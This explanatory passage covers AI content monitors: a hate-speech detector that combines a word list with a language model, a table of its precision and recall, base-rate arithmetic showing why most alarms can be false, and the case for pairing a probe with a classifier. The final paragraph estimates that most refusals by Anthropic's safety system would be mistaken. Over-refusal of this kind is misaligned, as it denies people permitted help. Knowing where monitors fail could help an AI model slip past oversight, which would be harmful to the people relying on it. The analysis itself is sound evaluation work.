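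### Starting from a word list

Liartis and colleagues' hate-speech detector analyzes finished text rather than a model's hidden states. Its lists contain 3,904 English terms from Wiktionary, along with 1,644 French and 288 Greek terms. Two legal experts checked every Greek entry and a tenth of the others.

The first branch of the detector reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that a plural matches the singular entry in the list. If it finds a listed term, it gives a language model the text and a description of the term's meanings, and the model decides whether the writer used the term offensively. The detector flags a text if either this branch or the one without a list flags it. If both do, a language model merges their explanations.

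The table shows precision and recall for the version that used Claude Sonnet 3.7, measured against the majority view of three annotators:

| Language | List branch | Branch without a list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| French | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Greek | 0.87 / 0.30 | 0.76 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.92 |

The list branch alone missed about 70 per cent of the hate speech, but it caught many tweets that the other branch missed. Adding it raised recall by 13 points in English. With a smaller model based on Llama, adding the list left the English F1 unchanged at 0.82.

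Precision depends heavily on how one treats disagreement. When Liartis and colleagues counted every borderline English tweet as harmless, precision fell from 0.92 to 0.47. When they counted these tweets as hateful, it rose to 0.98. (The paper's written rules for the two versions seem to be swapped, but the scores fit this reading.)

This method takes far more computation per text than a probe, because a language model has to process each one at least once. But it gives users a reason, such as which word is offensive and whom it insults, while a probe gives only a number. Annotators rated the Claude version's explanations 4.24 out of 5 in English and 3.35 in Greek, where more of the explanations were for false alarms.

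### Why most alarms can be false

Liartis and colleagues chose a roughly even mix of hateful and harmless tweets. Real traffic is rarely so balanced, and the imbalance can sharply lower the same monitor's precision.

Suppose one message in 1,000 is about a certain topic, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 messages, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 about the topic and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9 per cent, are correct. On a test set split evenly between the two kinds of message, 99 per cent of its flags would be correct.

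The English hate-speech detector would be affected more. If half of its test tweets were hateful, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 8 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, on a site where one tweet in 1,000 was hateful, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

A second monitor can remove most of these false alarms. If it had the same error rates and checked the 1,094 flagged messages, it would keep about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and 10 of the 999 false ones, so 90 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Two models that both react to the word "kill" would both flag the programmer's question about a Python process. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, their probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each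 other, which is a good reason to pair a probe with a classifier.

Most refusals can be mistakes even when the refusal rate is very low. Anthropic's system flagged 5 exchanges in 10,000 for refusal. If only one exchange in 10,000 was a real request for help with such weapons, at least four out of five refusals would be mistakes, even if the system caught every real request.
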